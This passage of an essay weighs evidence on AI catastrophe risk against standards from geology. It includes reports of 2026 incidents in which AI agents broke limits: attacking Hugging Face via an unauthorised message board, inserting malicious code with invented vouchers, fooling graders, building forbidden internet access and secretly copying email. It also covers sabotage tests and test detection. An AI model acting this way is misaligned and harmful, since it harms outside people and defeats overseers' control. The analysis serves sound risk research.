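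Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this in principle in December 2025 but doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because everyone has seen people miss parties, but nobody has seen whether a species survives powerful AI. A list made without that experience can omit the actual explanation, as happened when Gilluly ruled out both sources that Bretz had proposed for his flood and the water turned out to have come from a lake that Bretz hadn't listed.

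Another critic, Svarc (2025), argues in *Defending Alignment* that they haven't shown why powerful AI systems would fight humanity destructively, since countries have conflicting goals but usually don't destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter each other because they are roughly matched, and that a much stronger AI would have little to fear. This reply is good if one system or a united group becomes that strong, but weaker in Dung's scenario of many rivals.

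Asking sceptics for their own explanation is still useful, provided that believers have to answer questions too. Once Flint had said that certain gravel mounds in the scablands were river terraces, other geologists could check them for ripples. Similarly, if a sceptic's case against AI catastrophe depends on technical progress levelling off, evidence from the next few years can support or weaken it.

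### Whether AI is different

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. If AI spreads through the economy at a similar pace, people will have time to notice problems and fix them.

The usual answer is that AI differs from earlier technologies. In July 2025, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that AI could take over AI research, so its abilities could grow quickly without waiting for ordinary businesses to reorganise.

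That is a fair answer to the precedent because it explains a relevant difference. The electricity comparison depends on people having to adopt the technology before it can do much, and electric motors could not design better motors. Researchers can also test the claim by measuring how much AI speeds up research overall, including time spent on experiments, waiting for computing power and getting human approval. Merely saying that AI is unprecedented would not be a fair answer, because any counterexample could then be dismissed.

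People who warn of an AI catastrophe can't dismiss earlier false alarms about technology on the grounds that AI is too unusual to compare, and then cite Bretz and Alvarez as support. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about the coming decades, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that some objections to powerful AI may hold for decades but not for millennia.

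### Fear for reputation

The philosopher Huw Price thinks scientists neglect some dangers because studying them looks disreputable. In 2012 he was planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees that some of the centre's topics seemed "a bit flakey". Rees replied that this was why the project mattered.

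Price describes a "reputation trap" in which scientists avoid a subject because respectable people avoid it, and anyone who looks at the evidence with an open mind starts to seem less respectable. He says science usually recovers from such mistakes, but a long delay could be disastrous if the neglected idea were a warning. He acknowledges that most fringe ideas fail.

Price's main example, cold fusion, gives his argument little support. In 2015 he was encouraged by the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi's claim to have a working reactor, and he thought it was probably too late to keep the field out of the mainstream. An appointed expert then reported a successful year-long test, but Rossi's backers refused to pay Rossi an $89 million success fee, and he sued them and settled. Price concluded that what had come out in the case "did not inspire great confidence", and a later Google-funded programme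 had mainly negative results. He could reply that the test was worth doing anyway because a new source of clean energy would be so valuable. That is reasonable, but scientists can also neglect a subject for good reason.

Joseph Pardee would have been a better example. If Bretz was right to suspect that Pardee's supervisor had talked him out of a flood hypothesis, deference to a supervisor delayed progress in geology by some years.

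The stigma around discussing AI catastrophe seems to have eased. Price (2024), in *Calling Attention to Elephants*, says that the danger of losing control of AI was a fringe topic in 2011, and that some organizers of a public lecture by Tallinn in February 2012 worried that it was too "way out". By 2023 the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing it. Social pressure can also discourage criticism of claims about catastrophe. According to *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, a forum post by a critic of research on such risks, some people who shared the criticisms asked not to be named. *a case for courage when speaking of ai danger* advises people who are worried about AI to voice their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible, because listeners pick up on shame. This is probably good advice for persuading people, but listeners who respond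 to a speaker's confidence aren't weighing the evidence.

### Evidence for belief and evidence for action

Geologists could wait decades for proof because very little depended on the answer. The Missoula floods were long over, so other geologists' doubts about Bretz harmed only his reputation and what students learned. The ripples in the gravel would still be there to study later. Cascadia was the exception, and engineers there changed building standards before the evidence was complete.

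A future catastrophe could happen before anyone proves that it will. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, the total risk over the 33 years that Bretz waited for the decisive evidence would be about 3 percent. So a person can reasonably think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and still want precautions, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) respond to an editorial in which the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They argue that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They use examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that the standard of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, and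 criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

They also recall the *Challenger* space shuttle, which NASA launched in 1986 over the objections of engineers who feared that cold would stiffen its rubber seals. All seven people aboard died. Price and Connelly admit that those engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and that nobody is in quite that position with future AI. They suggest using the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk from AI. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives. But they don't say whether the limit applies to each new system, each year or the whole future, and a yearly limit would allow far more total risk than the same limit for all time.

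The threshold rule makes the comparison exact. Take a precaution when

s × p × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, s is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and C is what the precaution costs. If it removes the whole risk, the rule is simply to act when probability times loss exceeds cost.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the world's annual output, and each precaution in the table would halve the risk. The costs are invented. The last two columns use the tournament's two medians as sample probabilities.

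| Precaution | Cost | Worth it if the chance is above | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report dangerous test results | $10 billion | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |
| Outside experts must test every powerful system | $500 billion | 1% | No | Yes |
| A long ban on more powerful systems | $5 trillion | 10% | No | No |

This partly answers the objection that the probabilities are unreliable. The two groups of forecasters differ eightfold in their estimates, but this changes only one decision out of three. A comment on the newsletter of Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, recommends first finding the threshold for a particular decision, then asking whether the probability is above it. The answer is only partial because the estimates could all be too high or all too low, and because the loss, the cost and the effect of the precaution are guesses too.

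If L includes everyone who might ever live, the rule can justify almost any precaution against even a tiny chance of catastrophe. A one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing 10 quadrillion future people from existing is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and anyone can raise that figure by assuming more future people. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A common defence is to ignore probabilities that rest only on someone's assertion, since an equally baseless story could have the precaution itself cause the disaster. People who put the risk from AI at several percent aren't making this kind of argument, as the table shows without counting any future generations. Those who think the risk is minuscule but still want drastic action come much closer to making it.

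**Harm from precautions.** Precautions can create new dangers, so it isn't always clear which choice is the cautious one. A ban would delay medical advances, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if one of them failed. They prefer measures that help society withstand many kinds of attacks and accidents. Cappelen and colleagues describe how even safety research could backfire. In their example, a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is frightened enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They don't recommend causing or allowing accidents, but they want people to be ready to push for a ban after one.

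Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that policymakers should avoid choices with a high enough chance of very serious harm. If a thousand separate decisions to release a slightly better system each add a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, none looks alarming, but together they carry a 9.5 percent chance. The principle may favour each release but forbid the whole series, and it doesn't specify whether to judge the releases separately or together. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year's development makes the next year's more likely, and that a decision-maker should count this effect. They are right in theory, but in practice one company or country can decide only about its own next system, not about the series.

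### Evidence-based policy and its critics

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* in July 2025 that scientific understanding of AI's risks should guide government rules. A rule written too early can miss the real danger. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false news. When it released the model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but a law based on the same fear might have lasted for years. Such a law could also be broad. Cappelen and colleagues, considering what a lasting ban would have to cover, discuss versions ranging from a ban on systems more advanced than today's to a ban on machine learning or even programming languages.

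In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn against holding AI regulation to too high a standard of evidence. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence, which helped delay regulation. The evidence on AI is also skewed, because companies choose what to disclose about their own systems and because harms that have already happened are easier to study than harms without precedent. A government that insists on strong evidence before it acts will therefore tend to neglect unprecedented harms, however serious they are.

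The tobacco example shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, not that the demand is wrong. Firms that sell safety testing also have a financial interest in the debate. The argument about unequal access to evidence is stronger because it holds even if everyone is honest. Bretz's critics could visit the scablands without his permission, although most didn't, whereas outsiders can't inspect an unreleased AI system unless its developer lets them.

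Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for it. Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to speed up the production of evidence, for instance by making companies more open and protecting outside researchers who test their systems. Such rules are much less burdensome than a ban, so the threshold rule supports them even at low estimates of the risk. The two groups differ more over how much governments should restrict AI before that evidence is available. Waiting is less risky if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, and much riskier if AI can speed up its own development.

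## The evidence on AI catastrophe held to the tests used in geology

The risk of waiting depends partly on evidence that hardly existed in 2025, when most of those arguments appeared. In 2026, AI developers and outside investigators published much more about what AI systems do when they work unsupervised.

Like the 1980 Alvarez paper, which joined an impact to an extinction, the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe without precedent combines hypotheses that need separate evidence. There are at least three:

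- AI systems act against their developers' intentions in the real world.
- Their capabilities are becoming sufficient for great harm.
- The harm would be global and irreversible.

The geological cases suggest four questions to ask about each piece of evidence on AI catastrophe. Does it distinguish between rival explanations, as shocked quartz did between an asteroid impact and volcanic eruptions? Is there an adequate mechanism? Have independent groups replicated the finding? And did anyone say in advance what result would count against the claim, as Bretz did in 1925?

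### Systems that act against their developers' intentions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are programs that use an AI model to work through many steps on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their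 tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had a similar experience the same month. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

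**Security lapses.** Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that some critics blame many such events on poor security at the companies. There were certainly lapses. AISI had left the internet open, switched off the developers' safety filters, and sometimes worded the task so that it seemed impossible within the rules. At OpenAI, about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs really were impossible to exploit in the required way.

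Lapses explain how an agent could reach a stranger's project, but not why it would try to deceive the stranger. AISI's figures also show unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, compared with 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with five other models. If those five had broken the rules as often as Mythos 5 did, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 1 in 30,000. The test conditions alone therefore don't explain the behaviour. The comparison is crude, though, because some agents used material left by earlier ones, and the other models may have been less capable.

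**Mistaking real people for simulated ones.** In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. To find out whether this caused the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) reconstructed the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its progress to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the attack.

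If a factual mistake had caused the attack, adding information should have made attacks rarer. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, although Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. AISI had given no such instruction in July, so the set-up was partly to blame.

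The model's response also depended on timing. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays, a warning about real people before the attack reduced Mythos 5's chance of starting it from 83 to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent with explicit proof that the people were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the attack in 0 to 13 percent of replays.

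One weakness of these experiments is that the people in them were simulated, and a model might detect that. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their experiment for that reason. The July attack doesn't have this problem because its target was real.

**Seeking a passing score** is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Fortune (2026) described the OpenAI agents as looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos 5 stayed focused on its assigned task and had no aims of its own.

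Two details fit less well. Some OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to help the others. Training to cooperate might explain this, but the investigators didn't test that. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes another OpenAI agent that kept developing a forbidden way to reach the internet after its task had ended.

The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI systems will break limits to complete a task, but weak evidence that they have lasting aims that conflict with people's. More direct tests have mostly produced evidence against such aims. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four leading models the chance to sabotage safety research and confirmed no case of it. In a later test, UK AISI placed models partway through an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos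 5, continued it 7 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, never did.

### Mechanism, replication and prediction

This rule-breaking has a plausible mechanism. Developers train models partly by rewarding them when a grading program marks their work as successful. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out in September 2026 that if the grader misses cheating, the model still gets the reward and becomes more likely to cheat in similar ways. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach to its research environment more than two months earlier.

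Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly traced the breach to particular training, and the August investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. METR has called for inquiries into that question, according to The Decoder. The explanation is about as developed as Bretz's was in 1930, when he had named Lake Missoula as the source of the flood but nobody had shown that the lake had emptied suddenly.

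There may also be more than one mechanism. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was training meant to protect models from malicious instructions hidden in what they read, and better graders would not fix that.

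Several groups have now seen similar behaviour. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But outsiders depend on the developers for access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, and they could not run the model behind most of the attack. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5 percent of the agents involved were using it too. Their investigation was therefore a much less independent check than the blind tests of the Gubbio clay.

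The frequency of such behaviour is even less certain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of unauthorised access to real systems, all in tests that an evaluation partner had misconfigured. That is about 1 in 120 million, compared with 1 in 12 for AISI's runs. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the model probably had no opportunity to reach real systems in many of Anthropic's transcripts, and AISI had removed the usual safeguards.

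AISI writes that goal-directed deception of this kind had until recently been "largely theoretical", so people had predicted it in general terms, but a prediction that AI will sometimes misbehave is hard to get wrong. The details surprised even specialists, including Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said so on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues is closer to Bretz's test, because a steady fall in the attack rate would have supported the innocent explanation.

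### Capabilities sufficient for great harm

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. *Can AI Go Rogue?*, by SuanNi, describes this kind of result as agents running for more than two workdays, but the horizon measures human working time, and the AI may need much less.

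METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 50 percent success rate is also too low to rely on for a long operation. A plan that needs ten tasks in a row to succeed, each with an independent 50 percent chance, would work about once in a thousand attempts. At 99 percent per task, it would work about 90 percent of the time. An agent can often try again after a failure, but each failure gives defenders a chance to detect it.

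Longer horizons are weak evidence that AI systems are becoming dangerous, because systems that are only getting better at well-defined tasks would also score higher. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence, because the agents got into a real company's working systems. Together, they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think none could have achieved alone.

There is also evidence that present systems fall well short of catastrophic ability. SuanNi reports METR's finding that agents could secretly start small unauthorised operations but could not withstand a thorough investigation. OpenAI claims in its August technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but the outside investigators did not check this. In AISI's case, an alert person stopped the malicious code, and the institute admits that several attempts failed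 only narrowly.

A much faster rise in capability would need a mechanism, and the leading candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of research speed. This counts against the view that a runaway process has already begun, though the finding rests on the company's own measurements.

AI can do a great deal of work without doubling the speed of research. If it makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

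1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If programming takes 40 percent of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.56 times as fast, because everything else takes as long as before. Even instant programming would make research only 1.67 times as fast. But by the same formula, if AI made 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, research would go more than five times as fast.

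Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. This admission is useful, but it doesn't specify a result that would make the company abandon its conclusion.

### Global and irreversible harm

The claim that harm from AI would be global and irreversible rests on arguments and forecasts. Geologists in Cascadia could dig up physical traces of earlier earthquakes, but no earlier AI catastrophe has left similar evidence.

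When geologists have no precedent for an event, they can sometimes scale up a smaller one of the same kind. The 2026 incidents are the obvious candidates for AI, but to cause a global catastrophe, a system would have to keep operating after people tried to stop it, obtain the means to do enormous damage, and prevent any recovery. AISI terminated all its runs within an hour of the alert. Hindustan Times quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. That was a serious failure, but nobody has shown that any system could survive a determined worldwide effort to shut it down.

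The proposed mechanisms also differ. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* distinguishes people who use AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure from systems that escape control, perhaps after improving themselves faster than anyone can follow. Evidence that an agent cheats on tests has little bearing on whether a terrorist could build a biological weapon with AI.

Experts' estimates vary widely, partly because they concern different outcomes. The table adds the individual estimates reported by Axios to the survey and tournament results in the previous section.

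| Source of the estimate | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with good records, 2022 tournament (median) | 0.38% | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI specialists, same tournament (median) | 3% | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers, survey published in 2024 (median) | 5% | Extinction or something similarly bad |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
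| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10 to 20% | Human extinction from AI |
| Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI | Up to 20% | Human extinction from AI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |

Spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's figure implies a risk of at least 1 percent a year, and the tournament forecasters' figure implies about 0.005 percent. These differ by a factor of about 200. The forecasters answered before the systems of 2026 existed, so some might now give higher estimates.

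The individual estimates are not a representative sample, because journalists are more likely to quote a famous person who gives an alarming number. They are also not independent, because the people who gave them have read one another's arguments. Four similar estimates are therefore much weaker evidence than four laboratories finding the same mineral.

Waiting can't settle the matter soon either. Ten years of survival would favour someone who put the risk for that decade at zero over someone who put it at 10 percent by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

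### Observations that would move the odds

Since waiting for the catastrophe is no test, each claim needs earlier results that could count against it. These are some candidates:

| Claim | Would raise the odds | Would lower the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Systems act against their developers' intentions | Violations continue in ordinary use, with clear limits and achievable tasks, or the same unassigned aim appears across unrelated tasks | Violations disappear when developers stop rewarding cheating, including where a model has no sign that it is in a test |
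| Capabilities are becoming sufficient for great harm | Outsiders confirm a lasting doubling of research speed, or agents complete month-long projects against active defenders in a closed test | Horizons level off on a new set of longer tasks, or normal safeguards repeatedly stop attacks that outside testers stage |
| Harm would be global and irreversible | A system keeps running for weeks after its operators try to stop it, or one failure spreads through many organisations faster than they can recover | More capable systems still fail to resist shutdown in realistic drills, and organisations recover quickly from serious incidents |

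Some of these tests would take little work. Suppose an outside group repeated AISI's exercise with Mythos 5, using solvable tasks and explicit limits. If the model still broke the rules in 21 percent of runs, the chance of seeing no violations in 20 runs would be less than 1 percent. Twenty runs without a violation would be strong evidence that the original set-up had caused much of the rule-breaking. Ruling out rare violations would take far more runs. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 3,000 runs.

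Good behaviour in a test could still mislead if the model had detected the test. Anthropic's newer model Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, but its written reasoning mentioned more often that someone might be testing its alignment. The researchers think this may partly explain the improvement. Comparing a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in ordinary use would help show how much of an improvement comes from detecting tests.

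That comparison requires reliable records. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. More incidents or more publicity could have caused the rise. In October three US agencies published a voluntary definition of a "control incident", and Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for shared records of failures and near misses. Those records would be much more useful if companies also reported how many comparable runs had no incident, because a failure rate cannot be calculated from the number of failures alone.
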